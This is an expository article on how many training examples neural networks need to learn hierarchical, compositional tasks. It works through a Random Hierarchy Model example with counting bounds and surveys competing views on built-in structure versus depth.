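# How many examples it takes to learn hierarchical features, and what learning the rules saves

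## What is being counted

The sample complexity of a machine learning task is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. It varies enormously between tasks, and much of the difference comes from their structure. Many patterns are built from simpler patterns, which are built from still simpler ones: strokes make letters, letters make words, and words make sentences. A learner that works out how the parts combine can handle combinations missing from its training examples, so it may need far fewer examples than one that treats every combination as a separate fact, which needs examples of them all, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the input. Much of the theory about neural networks (programs made of layers of simple units that are adjusted to fit examples) tries to measure the gap between these two learners and determine which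 one a trained network resembles.

The usual setting is supervised learning. The learner receives labelled examples, each an input paired with the right answer, such as a photograph and the word "face". It is then tested on inputs outside its training set, and the share it gets wrong is its test error. In the doctoral thesis *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) defines sample complexity as the number of training points at which this error falls to a chosen level, say 1%. For networks that learn layered tasks like the one below, the error tends to stay near that of random guessing and then drop steeply as the training set grows, so the exact level makes little difference.

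### Edges, eyes and faces

In a photograph of a face, the smallest useful parts are edges, the short boundaries between light and dark. Some arrangements of edges make an eye, others a nose or a mouth, and eyes, nose and mouth in the right places make a face. Edges, eyes and faces are all features, meaning properties or parts that a learner can detect, but they are on different levels. Rules specify which tuples (ordered groups) of features at one level make which features at the next. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) start from this picture in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They note that in a trained network, units near the input tend to respond to edges and deeper units to things like faces, and that the primate visual cortex shows a similar progression.

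Many arrangements of edges make an eye, which can be open or half shut and seen from the front or the side. Cagnetta and colleagues call such arrangements synonyms, meaning different tuples of lower-level features that make the same higher-level feature. Abstraction means replacing the tuple with one symbol, "eye", without keeping track of which tuple produced it. A learner that does this can use that symbol in its rule for faces instead of listing every tuple, and what it learns about faces with open eyes carries over to faces with half-shut ones.

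A flat learner maps whole inputs to labels without forming intermediate features, so it treats the same face with its eyes open and with its eyes shut as two unrelated cases. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of input variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Petrini explains the curse with a grid. If each axis of a space is cut into ten steps, one dimension has 10 cells, two dimensions have 100, and ten dimensions have ten billion, so a learner that needs an example in every cell soon runs out of examples. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the effective dimension of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 10^7 labelled photographs, at roughly 50. A generic task in 50 dimensions would need something like e^50 examples, or about 5 × 10^21. Networks learn ImageNet from far fewer, so recognising photographs cannot be a generic task.

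### A task small enough to count

Photographs are too messy for exact counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues built the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial tasks that keeps only the levels, the rules and the synonyms. Every feature splits into k parts at each of the l levels, so the input has length d = k^l. Each level has v symbols, each feature has m synonyms, and there are n_c classes (the possible labels).

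Suppose features have two parts (k = 2), and there are three levels (l = 3), eight symbols per level (v = 8) and eight classes (n_c = 8). An input is then a string of 2^3 = 8 symbols, say digits from 0 to 7. The lowest rule table maps each of the 64 ordered pairs of digits to one of eight hidden symbols, a to h. The middle table maps each of the 64 ordered pairs of small letters to a capital letter from A to H. The top table maps each ordered pair of capitals to one of the eight classes.

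For example, suppose the lowest table sends (3,5) to c, (0,0) to a and (7,2) to f. The string 3 5 0 0 7 2 3 5 then becomes c a f c. If the middle table sends (c,a) to G and (f,c) to B, c a f c becomes G B, and if the top table sends (G,B) to class 4, the label is 4. Suppose the lowest table also sends (1,6) to c. Then (1,6) and (3,5) are synonyms, and 1 6 0 0 7 2 3 5 also belongs to class 4.

The table entries are random, except that each output appears exactly eight times in its table, so eight different pairs make each symbol (m = 8). With eight outputs, this covers all 64 pairs, so every string of eight digits is a legal input. Every position on a level uses the same table, so a pair at the start of the string turns into the same letter as it would at the end.

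Every string is legal here, and random sampling makes all strings equally likely. Unlabelled strings therefore carry no information about the rules, and all of it has to come from the labels. Photographs are different, because most arrangements of pixels are noise that no camera would record. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) shows how a learner can recover hidden levels from unlabelled strings, but its guarantee requires a grammar that forbids some tuples, which this one does not. Petrini, and Cagnetta and colleagues, trained networks on tasks with exactly the parameters used here, so the calculations can be compared with measurements.

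### Counting inputs

There are 8^8 = 16,777,216 possible strings, and 8^7 = 2,097,152 of them belong to each class. A flat learner doesn't generalize from one string to another, so it must see every string to classify them all correctly. If examples arrive at random, it will see many strings repeatedly before it has seen them all. Finding how many examples this takes is the coupon collector's problem, which Berend and Sher (2025) trace back to Abraham de Moivre in *On a Conjecture of Schilling Regarding the Coupon Collector's Problem*.

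The answer takes two lines. Suppose there are n different strings and i of them are still missing. A random draw turns up a missing one with probability i/n, so the learner waits n/i draws on average for the next new string. Adding up the waits from i = n down to i = 1 gives

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = n × H_n,

where H_n, the n-th harmonic number, is very nearly ln n + 0.577. For n = 16,777,216 it comes to 17.21, and the total is about 289 million draws, some seventeen times the number of strings.

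Most of those draws are spent waiting for the last unseen strings. The final one alone takes 16.8 million draws on average, and the last ten take 49 million. A learner allowed 10% error can stop much sooner. After P random draws, the share of strings it has not seen is about e^(−P/n), and it will guess seven in eight of those wrongly. Its error is therefore about (7/8) × e^(−P/n), which falls to 0.1 at about 36 million draws. This is the fairer figure to compare with what follows, though it is still more than twice the number of strings that exist. Some real networks behave similarly. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer, on a two-level version of the task, learned only after training on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs.

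### Counting rules

There are 16,777,216 strings, but the tables that label them have only 3 × 64 = 192 entries in total. Anyone who had the tables could label every string without having seen any of them.

How fast a learner could fill in the tables depends on what its examples contain. If the teacher gave intermediate labels, each example would reveal the hidden symbols as well as the final class. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, gives the example of asking the person labelling photographs not only whether there is a car in the picture but also where they see wheels, windows, dark areas and curves. In the running example, one such record reveals seven table entries, four in the lowest table, two in the middle one and one at the top. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*,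 observe that a learner with access to the intermediate symbols can read the rules directly from its examples.

The top table takes the longest to fill because each example shows only one of its entries. The coupon collector's formula with n = 64 gives an average of 64 × 4.744, or about 304 random examples, to see them all. By then the learner will almost certainly have completed the two lower tables, which fill two and four times as fast, so this is also roughly the average number needed to see every rule in the system. To be 95% sure of having seen every entry, a learner needs about 460 examples.

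Without intermediate labels the learner sees only strings and classes, and has to infer the tables. One can still ask how much there is to infer, by counting the possible sets of rules. A table assigns v^k pairs or tuples to v outputs so that each output gets v^(k−1) of them. The number of ways of doing this is

(v^k)! / ((v^(k−1))!)^v,

which for the running example is 64!/(8!)^8, about 1.8 × 10^52. The numerator counts the orders in which one could deal out all 64 pairs, eight to each output. The denominator removes the differences of order within each group of eight, which do not change the table.

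Multiplying the counts for the three tables overstates the variety, because the names of the hidden symbols are arbitrary. If someone swapped the letters c and f everywhere, in the outputs of the lowest table and in the inputs of the middle one, every string would keep its class. No quantity of labelled strings could reveal the swap. Korchinski and colleagues have the same proviso in their theorem, which promises recovery of the hidden levels only up to a reshuffling of the symbols on each. There are v! ways to rename the symbols of a hidden level and l − 1 hidden levels, so the count of distinguishable rule sets is

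[(v^k)! / ((v^(k−1))!)^v]^l / (v!)^(l−1).

(This takes n_c = v, as here. A vanishing fraction of rule sets coincide for another reason, when two hidden symbols happen to behave identically in every context; they do not affect the figures.)

The logarithm of this number measures how much the learner has to find out. Each table contributes 120.33 nats. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. The three tables total 360.99 nats, and the two renamings subtract 10.60 each, which leaves 339.8 nats, or 490 bits, enough to fit in 62 bytes. The flat learner allows any assignment of classes to strings, so it has to find out 16,777,216 × ln 8, or 34.9 million nats, about a hundred thousand times as much.

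This count sets a minimum number of labels. There are at most 8^P possible sequences of P labels. If that is fewer than the number of rule sets, at least two rule sets must produce the same labels on the same strings, and no learner could tell them apart. Each label supplies at most ln 8 = 2.08 nats, so a learner needs at least about 339.8 / 2.08 = 163 labels. Random examples require somewhat more, because even a learner that already had both lower tables would need about 240 draws to see 63 of the 64 top entries, with the restriction on outputs determining the last.

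A ceiling comes from a standard theorem about finite hypothesis classes, a hypothesis class being the list of candidate answers a learner is willing to consider. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give it with a proof of a few lines. Let |C| be the number of candidates, and suppose the truth is among them. Then any learner that always picks a candidate consistent with all its examples will have error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once it has more than

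(1/ε) × ln(|C|/δ)

random examples. With |C| at e^339.8, error ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), this is 10 × (339.8 + 3.0), or about 3,430.

A candidate is bad if it is wrong on more than 10% of strings. A bad candidate agrees with a single random example with probability below 0.9, and with all 3,430 examples with probability below e^(−343). There are at most e^339.8 bad candidates. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the chance that any bad candidate agrees with every example is below e^(−3), or about 5%. So whichever consistent candidate the learner picks, it is probably not a bad one. Blumer and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no labels, but the argument also works for more than two classes.

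The theorem includes a confidence level because a random sample can be unlucky. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only 39 examples, but halving the permitted error doubles the number required. A learner can also meet the 10% error standard without having learned all the rules. For example, one with perfect lower tables and six wrong entries out of 64 in the top table would have an error of 9.4%.

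### Exponential in what?

The literature on this subject uses "exponential" freely, and two papers can apply it to the same quantity to make opposite points. The number of strings, v^d, is exponential in the input size d. Written in terms of the number of levels l, it is v^(k^l), which is doubly exponential in l. The quantity m^l, which appears in most of the results on deep networks, is exponential in l. But l is only logarithmic in the input size (l = ln d / ln k), so m^l = d^(ln m / ln k), a fixed power of d and therefore polynomial in input size. In the running example the power is 3, and m^l = 8^3 = d^3 = 512.

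Holding v = m = 8 and k = 2 and changing only the number of levels shows how far apart these things are.

| Levels, l | Input size, d | Possible inputs, v^d | m^l | Entries in all tables | Fewest labels that could fix the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 8 | 64 | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 64 | 128 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 512 | 192 | 164 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 4,096 | 256 | 217 |
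| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 32,768 | 320 | 269 |

Each new level squares the number of inputs, multiplies m^l by eight, and adds 64 table entries. It also raises the minimum number of labels needed by about 53. In terms of information, a task with inputs twice as long is therefore only slightly harder.

Cagnetta and colleagues present growth like m^l as an escape from the curse of dimensionality. Korchinski and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, treat the same growth as a burden, because it is exponential in depth and they want a method whose requirements barely depend on depth. The two views are consistent because the first measures growth against the input dimension d and the second against the depth l. Ren and colleagues use both variables when they compare m^l for deep networks, which is polynomial in d, with m^(k^l) for shallow ones, which is exponential in d. Polynomial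 growth can still require many examples. The power depends on the number of synonyms per symbol, and with 64 instead of eight the growth would be d^6.

### A small count is not a method

The figure of 3,430 examples depends on the learner being able to find a rule set consistent with all its data. How it would do so is still unexplained. Trying the candidates one by one would mean working through a 148-digit number of them. Blumer and colleagues state that their general definition of learnability imposes "no restrictions of feasibility or even computability" on the learner, and they treat efficient algorithms separately.

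Examples can contain enough information to identify a function even when no practical procedure can learn it from them. Daniely points out that the function a learner wants could be a cryptographic one. A circuit of modest size can compute such a function, so the number of examples needed to identify it is small, but learning it from inputs and final labels alone is probably intractable.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, adjusting their connection strengths step by step to reduce their errors on the training examples, rather than by searching a list of rule sets. Korchinski and colleagues caution that information-theoretic results do not describe what gradient descent can learn from finite data. In the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, deep networks needed about n_c × m^l examples, which is 4,096 for the running example. This happens to be close to the theorem's 3,430 because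 the example has three levels. With five levels, the theorem's figure would rise to about 5,600 and the n_c × m^l figure to 262,144.

Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to expect a neural network to approach, and why. Some think a network benefits from compositional structure only if its designers build that structure in. Others think depth is enough, because a network with many layers can represent a function made of small parts compactly and can therefore learn it from few examples. A third group thinks trained networks mostly match patterns from their training data, and that they need more data for each additional step of composition.

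## The view that compositional structure must be built in

Researchers who want structure built in argue that if no data set can cover all the possible combinations of parts, a learner that depends on data alone will keep meeting combinations it has not seen. They conclude that its designers must give it a way to take inputs apart, such as an explicit store of parts, separate modules for separate jobs, or symbols that stand for whole categories. Convolutional networks already have a symmetry built in, because they apply the same detectors at every position in an image, but these researchers want much more built-in structure.

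### More scenes than photographs

The computer vision researchers Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu argued for this view in the case of images in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, which the online magazine The Gradient published in 2019. They imagine making a scene by picking objects from a dictionary and arranging them. The number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of objects. Even a single object gives exponentially many images, because other things can hide different parts of it and its surroundings can vary without limit.

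Even modest assumptions give an enormous number of possible scenes. A dictionary of 1,000 kinds of object, each seen from one of ten viewpoints, gives 10,000 object appearances. If a picture has 100 cells and five of them each hold one object, there are about 75 million ways to choose the cells and 10,000^5 ways to fill them. With 100 possible backgrounds, that makes 7.5 × 10^29 scenes. If each object has 20 patches, any of which may be hidden, the count rises to about 10^60. ImageNet has about 10^7 photographs, and a person who took in 30 images a second for sixteen hours a day would see about 5 × 10^10 in eighty years.

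There are far fewer parts than scenes. Each scene shows five of the 10,000 appearances, so by the coupon collector's formula about 20,000 random scenes would show every appearance at least once. A learner that could separate the objects in a scene, and keep what it learned about each, would then have seen every part it needed, while a flat learner would have seen only 20,000 of the 7.5 × 10^29 scenes.

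Yuille and Liu thought it highly unlikely that the deep networks of 2019 could handle numbers like these, and they pointed to failures that looked like early signs of the problem. In computer-generated rooms, a standard detector's score for finding a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. When researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, a network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do and jungles contain more birds than guitars.

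Yuille and Liu propose what they call a compositional model, which has an explicit stock of parts and a grammar. The grammar is a set of rules for assembling parts into larger structures. A learner could acquire both from limited data and then apply them to unlimited combinations. They consider ordinary deep networks, whose higher features respond to combinations of lower ones, compositional only in a weaker sense. As evidence they cite 2017 work in which a compositional model read CAPTCHAs (the distorted, overlapping letters that websites use to block bots) much better than deep networks did. That comparison predates today's large pretrained models and is little evidence about them. Yuille and Liu also concede that compositional models are hard to learn, because a person or an algorithm has to find the parts and the grammar, and researchers disagree even about what kind of grammar to look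 for.

Their complaint extends to testing, because a good average score on a test set may mean little if nobody can collect a representative set of images. In *Robust Object Detection Under Occlusion with Compositional Generative Networks*, a later talk, Yuille objects to the usual split of one balanced data set into training and testing halves, since both halves under-represent the same rare events. If a dangerous situation, such as a baby sitting in the road, occurs in one scene in a million, a random test set of 50,000 images has a 95% chance of containing no such scene. Yuille and Liu would rather use computer graphics to vary the known hazards one at a time and look for the worst cases, as engineers look for them in aircraft.

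This objection holds for rare events and for changes of setting, but the number of possible scenes does not by itself make a test unreliable. If a system makes errors on 10% of the scenes it will meet in use, the error rate measured on 10,000 scenes drawn at random from the same source will be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate 19 times in 20, whether there are 10^6 possible scenes or 10^60. The same holds for training. By the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, 3,430 examples are enough for the running example, and the formula does not include the number of possible strings. A count of scenes shows that data cannot cover them, but a learner will fail for that reason only if it depends on coverage.

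### Learners that depend on near neighbours

About twenty years ago, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux proved this for one large class of learners in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. These learners store their training examples and answer a new question by a weighted vote, in which examples closer to the new input count more, typically along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Their only built-in assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar answers. In the classical theory of such methods, if P examples give a certain error in one dimension, about P^((4+d)/5) are needed for the same error in d dimensions. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, about 4 × 10^21 are needed in 50 dimensions, the effective dimension that Cagnetta and colleagues estimated for ImageNet.

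Bengio and colleagues trace the difficulty to variation, the number of times the right answer changes across the input space, and not to high dimension alone. Along any straight line through that space, a Gaussian learner with P stored examples can switch between yes and no at most 2P times. A target that switches 1,000 times along a line therefore requires at least 500 examples, even if it alternates as regularly as the squares of a chessboard.

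Bengio and colleagues prove their sharpest result for parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so every string's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. They prove that a learner with Gaussians centred on the d-bit strings needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to solve the task, half the number of possible strings.

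The proof begins with a learner whose output is purely a sum of Gaussians. With one bit there are two strings with opposite labels, and each needs a Gaussian with the sign of its label. Adding a bit turns each old string into a pair of strings that differ only in the new bit and have opposite labels. A Gaussian centred on one string in a pair also contributes at the other, at a fixed fraction γ of its strength, where γ is between 0 and 1. Let a and b be the weights on the two strings, and suppose the first has a positive label. The argument for the shorter strings then requires a + γb to be positive and b + γa to be negative, which is possible only if a is positive and b is negative. So every one of the 2^d strings needs its own Gaussian, with the sign of its label.

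Adding a constant to the output has the same effect as adding an equal weight to every string, so it can replace missing Gaussians only where the signs agree, which is on at most half of the strings.

In the running example, a string's neighbours also predict its class poorly, though the problem is less extreme than with parity. Changing one digit of a string changes the pair containing it. The new pair produces the same hidden letter with probability 7/63, or one in nine, because seven of the other 63 pairs are synonyms of the original. If the letter changes, that change has the same one-in-nine chance of disappearing at the middle table and, if it survives, at the top one. The class therefore changes with probability (8/9)^3, or 70%, so two strings that differ in one digit share a class only 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% for two strings picked at random.

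Such neighbours are also scarce. Each string has only 56, so a learner needs about 300,000 random examples before it can expect to have seen even one neighbour of a new string. A vote among twenty neighbours would be more reliable but would take about six million examples, more than a third of all the strings. A flat learner that relies on similarity therefore does little better than one that memorises.

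The authors did not conclude that designers must put knowledge of each task into the learner. Parity varies as much as a function can, yet a few lines of code compute it. A learner with a general preference for functions that have short programs would find it quickly, even though that preference contains no specific knowledge of parity. The authors' proof also requires the learner to place its Gaussians only on the strings. If it may place them anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians are enough for strings of d bits. For 30 bits, that is 31 instead of at least 537 million.

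A neural network can change its internal detectors during training, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must behave like a nearest-neighbour vote. The deep networks of Cagnetta and colleagues, which learned the running example from about 4,096 strings, did not. The theorem and the count of scenes together rule out learning by resemblance, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network learns that way.

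### Networks made of modules

A modular network is a direct attempt to build the structure in. It divides its parameters among several smaller networks, each with its own job, whereas an ordinary "monolithic" network is undivided. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) calculated what this division should save. In their model, each module receives only a small, fixed number of quantities computed from the input, and the network adds up the modules' outputs. They assume the task has the same form.

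The number of examples a monolithic network needs to reach a given error grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A modular network needs a number that depends on the few dimensions each module receives, and this number stays the same as the whole input widens. On Petrini's grid, nine input dimensions make a billion cells, but nine modules that each take one dimension as input have only 90 cells in total.

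Boopathy and colleagues treat a network as a linear function of its parameters to get exact formulas. Such a network only learns how to weight a fixed set of features, so it cannot form the new intermediate features that a learner of hierarchical tasks would need. The theory's prediction that monolithic networks need exponentially many examples follows partly from this assumption. On a task they designed, they found that ordinary networks followed the predicted trends, although the test error was higher than predicted when there was little data.

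The task was to predict a sum of sine waves, each of which varied along a single direction in the input space. The researchers compared a monolithic network, a randomly initialized modular network, and a modular network initialized with a new rule. Before the main training begins, the rule chooses each module's direction by looking for directions along which small weights are enough to fit the data, on the idea that a wrong direction makes the data harder to fit. The network initialized with this rule needed the fewest examples. On the main version of the task, however, the randomly initialized modular network did worse than the monolithic one. Although it had the right architecture, gradient descent did not line up its modules with the parts of the problem.

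In a variant where each wave depended on the distance from a point, with five inputs and five modules, the unprepared modular network did reach a lower test loss than the monolithic one. The average loss over five runs was 1.302 (standard error 0.223) for the monolithic network, 0.555 (0.136) for the unprepared modular network and 0.393 (0.099) for the prepared one. The gap between the two modular networks is small relative to the uncertainty.

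The other test was Compositional CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each input was several of these photographs joined end to end, and the network had to classify each one. Six photographs have a million possible combinations of classes, but only 60 pairings of a position with a class. With the same number of training examples, the prepared modular network was more accurate than the other two, and it also handled combinations of classes that were missing from its training set. The rule had made each module sensitive to a single photograph before any training on the task.

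Both tasks suit the method because their answers are sums of independent parts. Yet the amount of data needed still grew with the number of dimensions, contrary to the theory, and Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks. Their results suggest that modules are useful when something also determines which part of the input each one handles, but in a photograph of a street, nobody knows in advance which pixels belong to which module.

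### Eight words from four aliens

People are the usual example of learners that need little data, and those who argue for built-in structure often cite them. *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples* (Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this ability goes. Participants saw drawings of four alien creatures and had to learn eight invented words, each naming a feature that a creature either had or lacked. For example, "zorp" meant that the body was a circle, and "nok" meant that the left antenna was dashed.

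A learner can get at most eight features from four examples in this way. Each word either applies or does not apply to each of the four aliens, which gives 2^4 = 16 possible patterns. The patterns come in opposite pairs, and a learner who does not know whether a word means "dashed" or "not dashed" cannot tell the two apart, so eight usable patterns remain. Eight features combine into 2^8 = 256 different aliens, of which the participants had seen four. In general, a learner can get 2^(P−1) features from P examples, and so 2^(2^(P−1)) combinations, hence "doubly-exponential" in the title.

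The analysis covered 98 people. About half of them learned the words one at a time. For each word, a "local expert" pointed to the aliens it described, and the participant wrote down what it seemed to mean. Their answers were right 65% of the time. They then saw 30 aliens drawn from the 256 and marked which of the eight words applied to each. They got all eight right for 40% of the aliens. The control group, which had the same four labelled aliens but skipped the word-by-word stage, got all eight right for 20%. Random marking would get all eight right for one alien in 256.

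One word, "yolm", applied to all four examples, so people had no creature without the feature for comparison. Even so, 23 of the 48 people in the first group worked out that "yolm" meant a solid tip on the right antenna. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that these people expected the feature to be about as complex as the others and worth naming.

The usual reply is that results like these reflect prior knowledge more than a better learning rule. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent some seventeen years learning to see, to move and to guess what other people will do. The alien experiment fits this reply well. Four yes-or-no answers about a word can single out one meaning from at most 16 candidates, and a drawing has far more than 16 describable properties, including its size, its position on the page and the exact angle of each antenna. The participants could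 succeed only because they already had a short list of likely meanings, such as round or not, solid or dashed, left or right. They combined these features freely, as a compositional learner should, but the experiment did not require them to discover a feature they could not already see and describe.

Such a prior did not have to come from a special architecture either. The researchers gave the same task to OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images. It judged 76% of the features correctly after word-by-word teaching, and 50%, no better than guessing, without it. Classifiers that relied on two networks trained only on images were at the level of guessing for six of the eight words. The researchers conclude that knowledge of language, and of how it connects to images, may matter a great deal here. o1 acquired that knowledge by training on a vast amount of data.

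This does not settle the dispute, because someone who favours built-in structure can answer that evolution supplied part of the human prior, and that o1 needed far more text than any child hears to acquire its own. Both sides accept that a good prior lets a learner pick up new tasks from few examples. They still disagree about how much data a general-purpose network needs to acquire one, and whether building in structure would reduce that amount.

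### Working backwards from the image

Yuille still holds a version of the view. In *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, Yuille and Kersten (2026) write that vision algorithms generally struggle with data from a source that differs significantly from their training data. They compare deep networks with Bayesian models, which treat vision as computer graphics in reverse. A Bayesian model combines a likelihood, the probability that a given scene would produce the image, with a prior, the probability of the scene itself, and selects the scene that best satisfies both. For example, a circular outline could come from several solids, but the prior favours a sphere.

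A network that goes straight from image to answer needs neither ingredient, and Yuille and Kersten accept that the optimal decision depends only on the final probabilities. They argue for modelling the ingredients anyway because this can be easier when data is scarce and can help a system move to new surroundings. They cite an edge detector from 2003 whose Bayesian design made it easy to adapt from images of house interiors to images of the countryside. They want to combine the two approaches, as Yuille did in 2019.

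The best recent argument for building in compositional structure is mathematical. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of getting from an image to a description of what it shows. An encoder maps the image directly to the description. A decoder generates an image from a description, so a system can perceive by searching for the description whose generated image matches the one it was given. They ask which of the two can be made to handle a penguin in a desert after seeing penguins only in snow.

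In the simplest case, every image is the sum of a contribution from the animal and a contribution from the background. Then

image(penguin, desert) = image(penguin, snow) + image(camel, desert) − image(camel, snow),

so three combinations determine the fourth. A designer can enforce this on a decoder by building it as a sum of separate networks, one for each concept. Another way is to penalise it during training whenever the effect of changing the animal depends on the background. Real objects block and shade one another, so Brady and colleagues also allow limited interactions between concepts, and a similar constraint on the decoder still works.

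The encoder has no such simple constraint. Brady and colleagues prove that the slopes and curvatures of a correct encoder around any given image can be almost anything, provided the image has at least as many pixel values as the cube of the number of values in the description behind it (at least 8,000 for a description of 20 numbers). The slopes and curvatures follow a pattern only along the thin set of images that the world can produce. To impose that pattern for penguins in deserts, the designer would have to know what images of penguins in deserts look like, and those images are missing from the data.

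Brady and colleagues' experiments partly support the theory. Encoders trained from scratch on computer-generated pictures of animals were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but failed on almost all unseen pairings of animal and background, although they had little trouble with unseen pairs of animals that did not overlap. A learned decoder improved results without additional data. Starting from an encoder that others had pretrained on a very large collection of images, with no constraint on its structure, also helped. Brady and colleagues take this to mean that scale can make up for missing structure, but that this requires more data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) adds that ordinary vision models benefit from a greater variety of combinations but not from more examples of the same ones.

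## The view that depth makes compositional functions cheap to learn

A network with many layers has some compositional structure because each layer works on the results of the one below. The mathematician Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning and vision at MIT, have argued for about ten years that this is how deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. In their view, the designer doesn't need to supply a dictionary of parts, as long as the target has intermediate steps and the network's connections can accommodate them. They first count the adjustable parameters a network needs, then turn to the number of examples.

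### Functions made of small functions

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Real and Boolean Functions*, start with a function of eight numbers that is computed in three stages. Four small functions each read one neighbouring pair of inputs and return a single number. Two more each combine a pair of those results, and a last one combines the two remaining numbers. The whole function forms a tree with eight inputs and seven nodes above them. The running example has the same shape, with rule tables in place of the small functions.

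Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general definition. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of sub-functions that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of sub-functions grows only polynomially with d. The diagram need not be a tree, because one result can feed several later nodes, but it cannot contain loops.

For a function on symbols, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) observe in *Why and When Can Deep* that this compositional structure replaces one d-dimensional table with d − 1 two-dimensional tables. In the running example, a table of 8^8 = 16,777,216 entries becomes seven tables of 64, or 448 entries. Using the same table at every position on a level reduces 448 to the 192 counted earlier. Poggio and colleagues stress that nearly all the saving comes from locality, meaning that each node reads only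 a few inputs, and that sharing tables adds comparatively little. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, five-layer networks with local connections clearly beat fully connected ones, whether or not they shared weights across positions.

### Why the errors add up slowly

With real-valued inputs, a network can only approximate its target. Let ε be the largest error allowed in the network's output. Suppose that all values lie between −1 and 1, and that changing any function's inputs by at most ε changes its output by at most ε. Poggio and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer then needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to approximate an arbitrary function of d inputs. A deep network with the same structure as a binary-tree target needs on the order of (d − 1) × ε^(−2), which Danhofer and colleagues round to d·ε^(−2). For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, ε^(−d) is 100 million and (d − 1) × ε^(−2)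 is 700.

Lookup tables show where both numbers come from. A table can divide each axis into ten intervals of width 0.2 and store the function's value at the centre of every cell. No point is more than 0.1 from its cell's centre along any axis, so the stored value is wrong by at most 0.1. With eight axes, the table has 10^8 cells, but a table for a node with two inputs has 100, so seven nodes need 700.

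The small tables feed one another, however, so their errors could build up. Write h for the true function at the top node and h1 and h2 for the true values it receives, and put a hat on each approximation. The total error is

h(h1, h2) − ĥ(ĥ1, ĥ2) = [h(h1, h2) − h(ĥ1, ĥ2)] + [h(ĥ1, ĥ2) − ĥ(ĥ1, ĥ2)].

The left bracket is the error from giving the true function slightly wrong inputs. Because the slopes are gentle, this error is no bigger than the larger of the two input errors. The right bracket is the top table's own error, which is at most ε. Each level therefore adds at most ε, and errors at different nodes on the same level do not add up, so the total for three levels is at most 3ε.

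The 700 entries therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.3. Guaranteeing 0.1 takes thirty intervals per axis, or 900 cells per node and 6,300 in all, which is still about 16,000 times fewer than 100 million. The theorem leaves out such constant factors. For networks instead of tables, Mhaskar and colleagues give an upper bound of 6(d − 1)ε^(−2) parameters, which is 4,200 when each node is accurate to 0.1.

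This bound depends heavily on the gentle slopes. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) shows that if each of l levels can magnify differences in its inputs by a factor of up to K, the error at the top is at most l × K^(l−1) × ε. With three levels and K = 1, this is the 3ε above. With K = 2, it is 12ε for three levels and about ten million ε for twenty, so the nodes of a deep, steep function may have to be extremely accurate.

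Smoother functions need fewer parameters. If the functions have β bounded derivatives, the exponents d and 2 become d/β and 2/β. With β = 2, the shallow network in the example needs on the order of 10,000 parameters and the deep one needs on the order of 70.

### What a shallow network cannot do

The figure ε^(−d) is the number of parameters a shallow network needs for the hardest functions of d inputs. It may need fewer for a compositional target, which could be one of the easier functions. For example, adding eight numbers is compositional, since they can be added in pairs, but a shallow network adds them just as well. Mhaskar and colleagues write that it is "misleading to conclude that deep networks always yield better approximations".

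Proofs that depth helps therefore rely on particular functions, and several are known. Poggio cites an example by Matus Telgarsky built from a tent function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 over the second half. Two ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can compute it. Feeding the output of one tent into another gives two tents side by side, and each further tent doubles the number again. Ten in a row take 20 units and produce a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer needs 1,023 units to produce the same zigzag, because each unit can add only one bend. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved that some functions of the distance from a centre point are easy to approximate with two hidden layers, but with one hidden layer the number of units needed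 grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

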